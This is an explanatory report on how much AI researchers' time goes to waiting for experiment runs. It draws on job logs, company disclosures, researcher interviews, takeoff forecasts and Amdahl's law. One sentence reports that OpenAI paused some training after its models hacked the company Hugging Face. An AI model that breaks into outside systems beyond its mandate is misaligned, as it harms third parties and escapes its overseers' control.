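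A researcher may also have her answer long before the run ends. The Microsoft study has loss curves for about 2,500 jobs. Around three-quarters of the successful jobs came within 0.1% of their lowest loss in the first 40% of the training. If such a job ran for ten hours, a researcher watching the curve might have moved on after four, though the log would still record ten. Some experiments depend on that last 0.1%, so an analyst estimating waiting time can't count only the first 40% of every run.

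The reverse also happens, when a run ends and nobody acts on it. The Shanghai records include the time between a failure and the restart. For 12 failures caused by network errors, the median was 7.4 minutes but the average was almost ten hours, so a few jobs must have stayed down for a very long time. The timestamps don't show whether the developers were asleep, busy elsewhere, or repairing the fault the whole time.

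An analyst who has each user's job history could look for signs of waiting in the timing of submissions. If a researcher submits a new run five minutes after the last one ends, and does this all day, she was probably waiting for each result. If she submits three unrelated runs while the first is going, she evidently had other things to do. However, a script that starts the next run automatically would produce the same pattern as waiting, and so would a researcher who happened to return from lunch as a run ended. The method might find differences between groups of users, but I would not trust it to estimate the percentage of time that any one group spends waiting.

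### Why short benchmark tasks are a poor substitute

One alternative is to give researchers a fixed task and time them. METR's RE-Bench does something like this to compare people with AI agents on machine learning research tasks, with eight hours per attempt for the human experts. Such tasks are useful for comparing performance because everyone faces the same problem and gets feedback quickly enough to try several solutions.

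These tasks are unsuitable for measuring waiting because they give quick feedback. No run in an eight-hour task can last longer than eight hours, so the task's designer limits how much waiting it can contain. In the example above, 99 of the 100 runs would each fit within that limit, but the remaining run accounts for 70% of the run time.

A benchmark also removes most of the choices that determine whether somebody is idle. The participant has one goal, a time limit and usually no second project. At work, the same person could start a long run on Friday, review a colleague's paper while another run is in the queue, or decide that an experiment isn't worth a week's wait. A study needs to measure these responses to waiting as well.

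### How to measure waiting directly

Owen's 2024 report for Epoch AI proposed recording researchers' screens to find out how they use their time. That would be a good start, but METR's labels show that it's often impossible to tell from a recording whether a person is blocked. A better study would combine the cluster's job logs, records of the researchers' work, and short questions sent to them at random times.

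The questions could appear on a researcher's screen a few times a day and take ten seconds to answer. They would ask what she is doing, whether the next step of her main project is waiting for a run, and if so, which run and whether there is anything useful she could do before it ends. Her answers would separate the two waiting shares:

| Is the next step waiting for a run? | Can she do something useful meanwhile? | What the moment counts toward |
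|---|---|---|
| No | | Neither share |
| Yes | Yes | The elapsed waiting share |
| Yes | No | The elapsed waiting share and the idle share |

A separate answer for "waiting for an AI agent" would distinguish that delay from run time. If the prompts come at random moments and everyone answers, the fraction of answers in each row estimates the fraction of working time spent that way. Nobody has to remember or add up their hours. A researcher who is blocked for 20% of the week will be blocked at about 20% of the prompts, even if she would have guessed 5% or 50%.

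The number of people matters more than the number of prompts, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Suppose the true share is 20% and the study collects 4,000 answers. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2, the effective number of independent answers is

4,000 ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × 0.2),

where m is the number of answers per person. With 50 people who answer 80 times each, that is only 238, for a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 200 people who answer 20 times each, it is 833, and the margin falls to about 2.7 points. The second study would also interrupt each person far less.

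Missing answers could cause more error than a small sample, because someone with nothing to do is more likely to answer a prompt than someone working on a difficult bug. If blocked researchers answer 90% of prompts and busy ones answer 60%, a true share of 20% would appear as 27%. The job logs help because they also cover the times when prompts went unanswered. If people skip far more prompts when they have no run under way, the analyst can give more weight to the answers they did send at such times. The correction would be imperfect, since people with runs under way may be busy too.

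The logs are also necessary for nights and weekends, which count toward the elapsed waiting share but not the idle share. Prompts would be unwelcome at night, so when a run ends outside working hours, the researcher could report the next day whether her project had needed the result and when she first looked at it, and the log would supply the exact times of the run. If she also noted which decision each run was for, the study would have the order of the steps as well as their lengths, and could begin to estimate the serial fraction.

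The work records could include code changes, calendars and, for volunteers, screen recordings. They would mainly be used to check researchers' answers. If a researcher answers that she is blocked and has nothing else to do, but her records show that she wrote code for the next half hour, she may have understood the question differently from her colleagues. Much of the screen footage may be unusable, since METR could analyse only 84 of its 143 labelled hours.

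Confidentiality would be an obstacle here too, but the company could keep the logs to itself and have outsiders check the method. It would only need to publish the fraction of prompts in each row of the table, the number of people who answered, and the dates. Competitors couldn't use these to work out how many chips it has.

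## What do AI companies report about their own researchers' time?

No AI company appears to have published a study of how much time its researchers spend waiting for experiments, although Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how AI is changing their staff's work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released a staff survey (December 2025), an account of AI inside the company (June 2026) and an index of automation (September 2026). The first two contain no figures for waiting, run time or how researchers divide their day. They mostly measure how much people produce and how much of the work Claude does, and both can rise a lot even if experiments take just as long.

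### Anthropic's survey of its staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic (2025) published the results as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28% and 20%.

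Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* lists all 24 questions put to respondents, none of which was about waiting. Respondents reported whether Claude had changed the time they spent and the amount they produced for each of 11 kinds of task. These included debugging, writing tests and data science, but not running experiments.

In Anthropic's survey, people reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more. Some spent more time, often because they had to clean up Claude's code. Anthropic couldn't tell how people used the time they saved. If a researcher saved an hour of coding and then waited an extra hour for a run, the survey would record only the hour saved.

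The sample probably inflates the productivity figure. About half the respondents answered a post on the company's internal chat, and the rest replied to direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. People with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also had to give their names to their employer, which sells Claude.

In the transcripts, building new features made up 54.6% of the pretraining team's use of Claude Code, and much of this was running extra experiments. So at least some of the time saved on coding went into running more experiments. If the cluster was already full, these extra runs would make everyone else wait longer, but Anthropic doesn't report their number, size or time in the queue.

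### What the 2026 figures count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) relies more on the company's records. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

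The closest thing to a figure on run time comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that a year-long training run could finish in a week. But the test shows that better code can shorten a run, which an estimate that treats run time as fixed would miss.

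Anthropic also compared people with agents on an open research problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in roughly a week. A group of agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours. That total adds up the hours of agents working in parallel, so it doesn't show how long the project took or how much of that time was spent running experiments.

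The September 2026 index measures how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of it in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based the index on internal messages and other work records, using a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for producing such figures and that AI systems may end up rating work that AI produced.

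Neither of these accounts gives a figure for time spent waiting, nor does Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Waiting time can't be calculated from the 26%, because the share of work that Claude leads doesn't show how long the work takes or whether anything depends on it. If Claude takes over the analysis code that a researcher used to write during a three-day run, its share goes up but the project still finishes on the same day.

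OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, reports that agents are monitoring more runs, which probably saved researchers some attention. We can't convert this into hours because we don't know whether people previously watched those runs themselves. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* notes that OpenAI also disclosed in early September that it had paused some training after its models hacked the company Hugging Face. Researchers whose runs are paused for safety reasons have to wait, no matter how many chips they have or how fast they think.

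### Four times the output

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI models. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras such as tools that nobody would have built by hand.

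Anthropic's figure for output per person doesn't show that its research projects now finish in a quarter of the time, because output per person and project speed can change by very different amounts. In the earlier example, a researcher rotates among three projects, each of which needs one day of her work and then two days of running. If AI cuts her part to a quarter of a day, each project takes two and a quarter days instead of three. She could still complete four times as many projects if she rotated among nine and had enough compute to run eight at once.

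| | Without AI | With AI and four times the chips | With AI and the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her work per result | 1 day | ¼ day | ¼ day |
| Projects she rotates among | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Runs under way at once | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Results per day, all projects | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Days between results on one project | 3 | 2¼ | 3 |

With four times the chips, she gets four times as many results, so "four times the output" is right. But each project moves only a third faster, because every result still needs a two-day run. With the same number of chips, she gets no more results, but she might still answer "four times" if she counts code and analysis as output, since she can produce these four times as fast.

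Most projects also involve more than one person. If five people each become four times as productive but the project depends on a sixth who doesn't, the project may finish hardly any sooner. The median answer in a poll doesn't measure this effect, because each answer covers only one person's output.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what a similar fourfold figure from Anthropic could mean. The figure appears in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks. One interpretation is that Anthropic would be equally happy if all its technical staff lost their AI tools but could do four hours of work in every hour. Even on this interpretation, the gain is in labour, so a week-long experiment would still take a week.

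An outside estimate from shortly before the Mythos announcement is much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the "serial research engineering speed-up" at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Some of the difference could be due to the newer model, and some could be because the 1.6 refers to engineering work getting done sooner, while the 4 refers to how much people produce.

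### Could the researchers be misjudging it?

People may judge a new tool by the tasks it has sped up and overlook the ones that now limit their output. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else, and AI cuts the coding to two hours. The same work now takes 22 hours instead of 40, so she can do about 1.8 times as much. But she notices that coding is ten times faster, so she might well say she gets four times as much done. A fourfold gain would require AI to save her 30 of the 40 hours, and she spent only 20 of them coding.

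Researchers deal every day with the work that AI hasn't sped up. Someone who now spends most of the week checking code or waiting for chips will probably notice, and will take it into account when asked about her total output. She may also have changed how she works. If coding now takes little effort, she can do more of it, for instance by replacing an afternoon of reading with a quick experiment that an agent writes. AI would then speed up a larger share of her work than her old timetable suggests.

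I find this a convincing argument that researchers know what is holding them up, but a less convincing one that they can quantify the overall gain. Anthropic's researchers had to imagine having no AI at all, which made their comparison harder than the one that programmers in METR's trial got wrong. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not personally written any code for about five months, and someone in that position may struggle to remember how long coding used to take.

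Anthropic expects the true gain in March to have been somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) considered an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. A poll of 130 people has a larger sample, but that wouldn't correct a mistake that most respondents share.

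In a November 2026 report based on internal data and researcher interviews that Anthropic provided, METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times. This is compatible with the poll's fourfold gain in output, although the two figures have different baselines. METR compared the pace with that of a period when staff already had some AI tools, while the poll compared output with having none.

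The part of METR's report most likely to cover waiting, its analysis of individual bottlenecks, isn't public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but notes that Anthropic removed the analysis. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

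### When code review becomes the slow step

Anthropic has publicly named human code review as a new bottleneck, which arose as its staff produced more code. For example, an engineer who used to spend four hours a week reading colleagues' code would need 32 hours to read eight times as much at the same pace.

Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective test, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for Claude. It would have missed the rest, so people still have reason to read the code.

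If a researcher waits two days for a code review, the delay doesn't count toward the elapsed waiting share because the researcher isn't waiting for a run. Extra chips wouldn't shorten it either. If asked in 2024 what slowed them down, Anthropic's engineers might have talked much more about writing code than reviewing it. The answer changed within two years, so measurements of how researchers spend their time can become outdated quickly.

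Besides slower review, Anthropic may now have longer waits before anybody tries a good idea, because it reports far more new ideas, tools and projects than it has the capacity to pursue. Other delays have become shorter. One engineer in the 2025 study said that building something, scheduling meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks. With Claude, this could be done in a working session of a couple of hours, because colleagues could give feedback while the changes were being made.

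### Researchers' remarks about experiments

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, who then worked on the Gemini models at Google DeepMind, guessed that the Gemini programme might go five times faster with ten times the computing power. This was one person's guess in conversation, and it predates today's coding agents. It suggests that a lack of chips held the work back, but it doesn't show whether more chips would have helped by shortening each run, letting more runs happen at once or allowing larger models. It also doesn't suggest that anyone was idle.

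A researcher in Anthropic's 2025 study ran many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches to a problem, and compared this to having a million horses rather than a faster car. This fits the middle column of the table, where the researcher tries many more ideas but doesn't find out whether any one of them works much sooner.

Another Anthropic employee, quoted in 2026, said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. This is plausible for small experiments, where writing the code used to cause most of the delay. It can't be true of an idea that takes a week of training to test, unless the models have also found a much shorter test. Anthropic chose the quotation, and it's unclear from the quotation what kind of experiment the employee had in mind.

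Anthropic itself says, more generally, that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how fast experiments run, how many can run at once and how quickly results arrive. It gives no figures to quantify this claim.

### Who waits when agents start the runs?

Coding agents can launch an experiment, monitor it and read the result, which changes who has to wait. Suppose the researcher with the twelve-hour overnight run spends each working day analyzing the last result and preparing the next experiment, then starts another run at 5 p.m. She gets one result every 24 hours, and the project is on hold during the run for 50% of that time, though she spends none of her working day waiting.

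If an agent reads each result as soon as it arrives and needs one hour to prepare and start the next run, the project gets a result every 13 hours and moves about 1.8 times as fast. The project now spends 92% of its time waiting on a run, but a survey of the staff would find no increase in idle time because nobody sits idle during the runs.

The gain can disappear if a person has to approve each run. Suppose the researcher approves a run at 9 a.m., it ends at 9 p.m., and the agent has the next experiment ready by 10 p.m. If she doesn't look until 9 the next morning, the agent waits 11 hours and the project is back to one result a day. A faster agent wouldn't help, but she could fix this by checking her phone before bed or by approving several possible next steps in advance.

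People also wait for agents. Between February and August 2025, the longest chain of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript at Anthropic, and the number of times people stepped in fell from 6.2 to 4.1. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (ypyl, 2026) summarises a later study of Claude Code in which the time agents worked on their own nearly doubled in three months, though that study wasn't limited to Anthropic's researchers. When agents work alone for longer, people wait less often but for longer, and an hour is enough time to do something else, which two minutes hardly is. Some of Anthropic's engineers keep at least a few copies of Claude running constantly, so one usually needs their attention.

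| Who or what waits | For what | Would faster AI thinking shorten the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher | An agent that is writing an experiment | Yes |
| An agent | A run it has started | Only if it finds a shorter test or faster code |
| An agent | A person's answer or approval | No, unless it can go ahead without one |
| Finished code | A human reviewer | Only if AI does more of the reviewing |

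The agents' records could show how long each of these waits lasts without a survey. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. That average combines agents that were busy writing code with agents that had started a long run and were waiting for it to finish. Anthropic could separate the two by matching the agents' records to the cluster's job logs. For any project that agents carry out from start to finish, this would show what share of the elapsed time was spent waiting.

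## What do researchers think would stay slow if thinking were nearly free?

An interviewer can find out how much of a project depends on its experiments by asking a researcher to imagine that the rest of the work took almost no time. The interviewer describes a company with a vast supply of AI workers, and the researcher picks a project they have finished. The interviewer then asks how long it would have taken there and what would have kept it from going faster. The researcher doesn't have to remember how many hours they spent waiting. If they say an eight-month project would still have taken four months, something other than thinking and coding must account for most of those four months, and they can say what it was.

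Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson used this method in the five March 2024 interviews that Forethought published a year later. They asked each researcher to suppose that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply the company's cognitive labour by 900. The supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate chips. The experiments themselves would run no faster, so each copy could do a month of thinking during a one-day run.

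Each researcher started with a real project that had lasted at least a month. They then estimated how long the imagined company would need to make 3, 10 and 30 years of ordinary AI progress, though some answered for other periods. The last column shows the ordinary time divided by the estimated time.

| Researcher | Speed-up of their own project | Overall AI progress | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
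| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 1½ | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Most of the five researchers named experiment run time as the main constraint, and nobody estimated a speed-up close to 900-fold. Researcher 3 thought an eight-month project would take three or four weeks, or possibly only two to seven days (a 35- to 120-fold speed-up). Taken at face value, the answers about projects imply serial fractions ranging from less than a tenth to two-thirds.

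The researchers also disagreed about whether the gains would last. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speed-ups over longer periods, while Researcher 4 expected smaller ones. One interviewee argued that once the company had made the easy improvements, further ones would bring less and less without more chips. Another expected a new paradigm comparable to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) within three to ten years, and thought abundant thinking would greatly speed up the exploratory work.

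The figures for overall progress understate how much faster the research itself would go. Ten years of ordinary progress include ten years of growth in computing power. If the imagined company made the same progress in two years, it would have only two years of that growth and would have to make up the difference with better methods.

### Could AI workers shorten the experiments?

When a researcher named computing as a bottleneck, the interviewers asked how much each of a list of workarounds would help. Unless the researcher said otherwise, the answers apply only to the experimental part of a project. For example, if experiments take six weeks of a ten-week project and AI workers halve that time, the project still takes seven weeks.

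| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of chips and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster | Whole project 20% faster |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | Whole project 10 to 100 times |
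| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively speeds things up" | Matters little |
| 5 | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster | Whole project 5% faster |

Researchers may disagree about bugs partly because they use the word differently. Errors in code waste little time in large experiments, because teams usually test these experiments at a small scale first. They waste more time in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. An experiment can also run without errors but answer the wrong question. One interviewee counted this as a bug too, and thought avoiding such mistakes would save a lot of time.

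One researcher thought that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Others saw more room for improvement. AI workers could read the entire research literature, which no person can do. One interviewee also suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value. A company that picked more of those experiments would learn more from the same amount of run time.

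Smaller experiments would shorten the waits most directly, if their results carried over to large models. Researchers already use them widely, and since most of the effort in them is writing code, faster coding would allow many more. However, some techniques work only at large scale. One interviewee gave the example of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. This works with GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models would have dropped it.

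*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses company data to estimate how far thinking can replace computing. The result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, thinking can hardly replace computing. If small experiments can replace large ones, progress depends much less on the supply of chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues consider it unclear which is true. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and more research might improve those predictions.

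Interviewees disagreed most about how well companies allocate their resources. One view was that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. Another was that human companies waste a lot of effort because some teams do work of doubtful value and executives can't keep track of everything, and that AI workers might coordinate better. But the researcher who argued this also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies run anyway. Another interviewee warned that extra workers could slow a project down because they would all have to review each other's code.

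A company could also switch to research that needs few chips. One researcher pointed out that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of the computing and that a lack of skilled people limits it more than a lack of chips does. Robotics would benefit less, because robots have to collect data and run tests in the physical world, and more thinking wouldn't speed that up.

### Polls about having more or fewer chips

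In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reuse the Forethought answers, along with three informal surveys, to estimate how quickly AI could improve itself. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They estimate that with a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that does the best human researcher's job 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies, algorithms would improve 25 times as fast as with people alone.

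| Who answered | Imagined change | Median effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | Ten times the computing power | 1.2 to 2 times, toward the upper end |
| Six AI safety researchers on Slack | Ten times the computing power | 1.18 times |
| The same six | A tenth of the computing power | 0.6 times |
| Eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | All colleagues as good as the best, compared with all at the median | 6.25 times, or 3.25 times from better choice of experiments alone |

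In one calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland treat somebody who thinks 30 times faster as having a thirtieth of the chips per hour of thinking. The six safety researchers expected to work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 40% is closer for researchers at leading companies, who need more computing, and they extend this to 22% for a thirtieth of the chips. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives a speed-up of about 7. A table in the forecast credits the 40% to a survey, but it is their own adjustment, and the result depends heavily on it. If the unadjusted 60% applied to every tenfold cut, the same reasoning would give

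30 × 0.6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 30 × 0.47 ≈ 14,

which is twice as much.

They then multiply the 7 by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher. They reduce the result again, to 26, because the copies would share the same blind spots.

A second calculation starts from the Forethought interviewees' estimates for overall progress, a speed-up averaging about 5 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland want the speed-up of algorithmic progress alone, so they double this figure, because roughly half of today's progress comes from training with more computing power. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for skill and get 24. They are surprised that the two methods agree so closely, but both take the 2.5 from the same survey of eight friends, so the methods are less independent than they appear.

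Their third method, which multiplies the separate ways AI could speed up research, gives a speedup of 417 times, which they reject as too high. Similarly, in the Forethought interviews, Researcher 3's four factors multiply to between 400 and 20,000, yet their main estimate for a project was 8 to 11. Across the interviewees, Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate an average of 14 from the separate factors, compared with about 5 from the direct answers. One reason not to multiply the factors is that they overlap. For example, removing an experiment's bugs saves no time if a better plan makes the experiment unnecessary.

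The polls about chips are a poor measure of waiting. Suppose one researcher has a week-long run that extra chips can't shorten, and another spends nearly all her time writing and seldom uses the cluster. Both might say that ten times the computing power would make them only 20% faster, even though most of the first project is waiting and almost none of the second is.

In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They published a revised model that month, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

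### What later participants named as constraints

Two studies from 2025 asked more people, though neither asked directly about run time. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Computing came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five.

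The planned questions covered how AI might speed up research, what risks this would bring and what governments should do. Participants who didn't mention computing may still think it matters. Among the 11 who did mention it, some expected engineers to overcome the shortage by building more, whereas others saw physical limits that could prevent explosive growth. Field grouped the answers into themes without a second person to check the categories.

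One researcher at a leading company described human time as a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once AI systems could judge their own answers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues instead that AI companies are currently limited by computing power for experiments rather than by a lack of researchers. Both could be true of the same company. If its cluster is always full and its researchers have more ideas than they can code, adding either computing power or researchers would help.

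Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, AI workers that produce thousands of ideas might only lengthen the queue for the cluster, because the company would have to test the ideas to find out which work.

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities instead of speed-ups. The participants were eight "experts", who had experience forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements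 in algorithms.

| | Experts (8) | Superforecasters (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The experts' median hardly changed when they assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long projects. They may have expected slow experiments or scarce chips to hold progress back anyway, or they may have already thought such AI likely, so assuming it changed little. The medians alone don't show which explanation is right.

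When the experts instead assumed that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This assumption is closer to the Forethought scenario, in which four of the five interviewees estimated an overall speed-up of at least threefold for the shortest period they considered.

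Both groups thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply. They expected post-training, the further training and other improvements that follow a model's first large training run, to accelerate the most. This fits the Forethought interviewee's remark that fine-tuning uses few chips. METR warns that some of the medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

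The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the pilot and separately mentions that researchers need a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model, a delay the survey didn't isolate.

### Run time, scarce chips and better choices

When interviewees say computing is the constraint, they may mean any of several delays. Suppose a project needs four runs of a week each and the company has one available machine. If the runs are independent, three more machines cut the four weeks to one. If each run depends on the result of the one before, extra machines don't help. And if a better researcher would have skipped two unnecessary runs, the project could have finished in two weeks on the original machine.

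The Forethought interviews include all of these cases. One researcher described a backlog, which is queue time. The estimates for better design and allocation partly reflect choosing different experiments. Only some of the answers concern how long a necessary run takes, and the published speed-ups combine those answers with the others.

The method also requires people to imagine something that nobody has experienced. Chan and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, and argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This may be easier to judge, since many researchers have worked on an understaffed team. The two questions can have very different answers even if experiments take up most of a project. For Researcher 1, thinking and coding might take up a third of the project. Eliminating that work would make the project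 only 1.5 times faster, but doing it ten times more slowly would make the project take four times as long.

These samples share a weakness with Owen's, because the interviewers often relied on people they knew. Forethought's interviewers found all five participants through their professional networks and think the participants' views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through contacts or recommendations. Some people may have taken part in more than one study. One Forethought interviewee said they were glad to hear that others had named computing as a bottleneck, so at least one participant learned about others' answers during the interview.

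Anthropic's recent experience allows a partial check. In a note that gives his own opinion, METR researcher Thomas Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in code per contributor and assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents multiplied a researcher's output by about 2.8, and prefers 2.5 after allowing for code of little value. Anthropic had said in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a doubling. Kwa thinks the difference probably arises because research also needs computing, which coding agents don't provide. He uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt has suggested:

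overall speed-up = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

With computing power held constant, a labour speed-up of 2.83 gives an overall speed-up of 1.77. In 2024, most of Forethought's interviewees expected this kind of shortfall. But the exponents are a rough suggestion, and Anthropic also said that AI was helping mainly with engineering rather than research judgement, so some of the shortfall could come from the kinds of thinking AI doesn't yet do well.

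Today's training runs, which can take three months or more, would eventually be too long for much larger speed-ups. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which AI workers replace all human researchers, no other bottleneck appears, and the pace of progress rises tenfold within about 18 months. A three-month run would then take as long as two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace. To keep up that pace, companies would have to train models much more efficiently or keep improving existing ones instead of training new ones from scratch.

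Chan and colleagues say that direct evidence is lacking on how much such slow processes limit progress, even though the group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much their research is slowed by training runs and experiments.

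## How is a waiting share turned into a limit on the speed of research?

If we knew what share of a project's time went to runs that nobody could shorten, Amdahl's law would give the most that faster thinking could speed the project up. The law comes from an argument about computer design. Amdahl (1967) doubted that linking many processors would make computers much faster, because some of the work had to happen in order. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping" that managed data. He thought a specialised machine might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping would therefore limit a computer to five to seven times its ordinary throughput, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

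His paper contains no equations, and others later wrote the argument as a formula. To apply it to research, we treat experiment runs as the housekeeping and faster thinking as the extra processors.

### From a serial fraction to a speed-up

*GPU Methodologies for Numerical Partial Differential Equations* (2021) derives the law by comparing the time a task takes before and after the change. The same steps work for a project. Let the project's present duration be 1, and let f be its serial fraction, the part that would remain if all human thinking and coding took no time. If thinking and coding become s times faster, the serial part still takes f, and the rest shrinks from 1 − f to (1 − f)/s. The speed-up S is the old duration divided by the new one:

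S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/f, the speed-up if thinking were instant.

| Serial fraction (f) | Thinking 4 times faster | Thinking 30 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 | 23.3 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |

When f is large, most of the possible speed-up comes from the first increases in thinking speed. With f at 50%, making thinking four times faster gives a speed-up of 1.6, and even instant thinking would give only 2. *High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014) warns that speed-ups beyond about 100 require extremely small serial fractions (the equivalent of f here), which are sometimes impossible to reach. Even with instant thinking, a 100-day project could become 100 times faster only if its runs took no more than one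 day in total.

Amdahl concluded that effort spent on improving parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. Under the formula, if f is 20% and thinking is already 30 times faster, doubling the speed of thinking raises the overall speed-up only from 4.4 to 4.7, while halving the run time raises it to 7.9.

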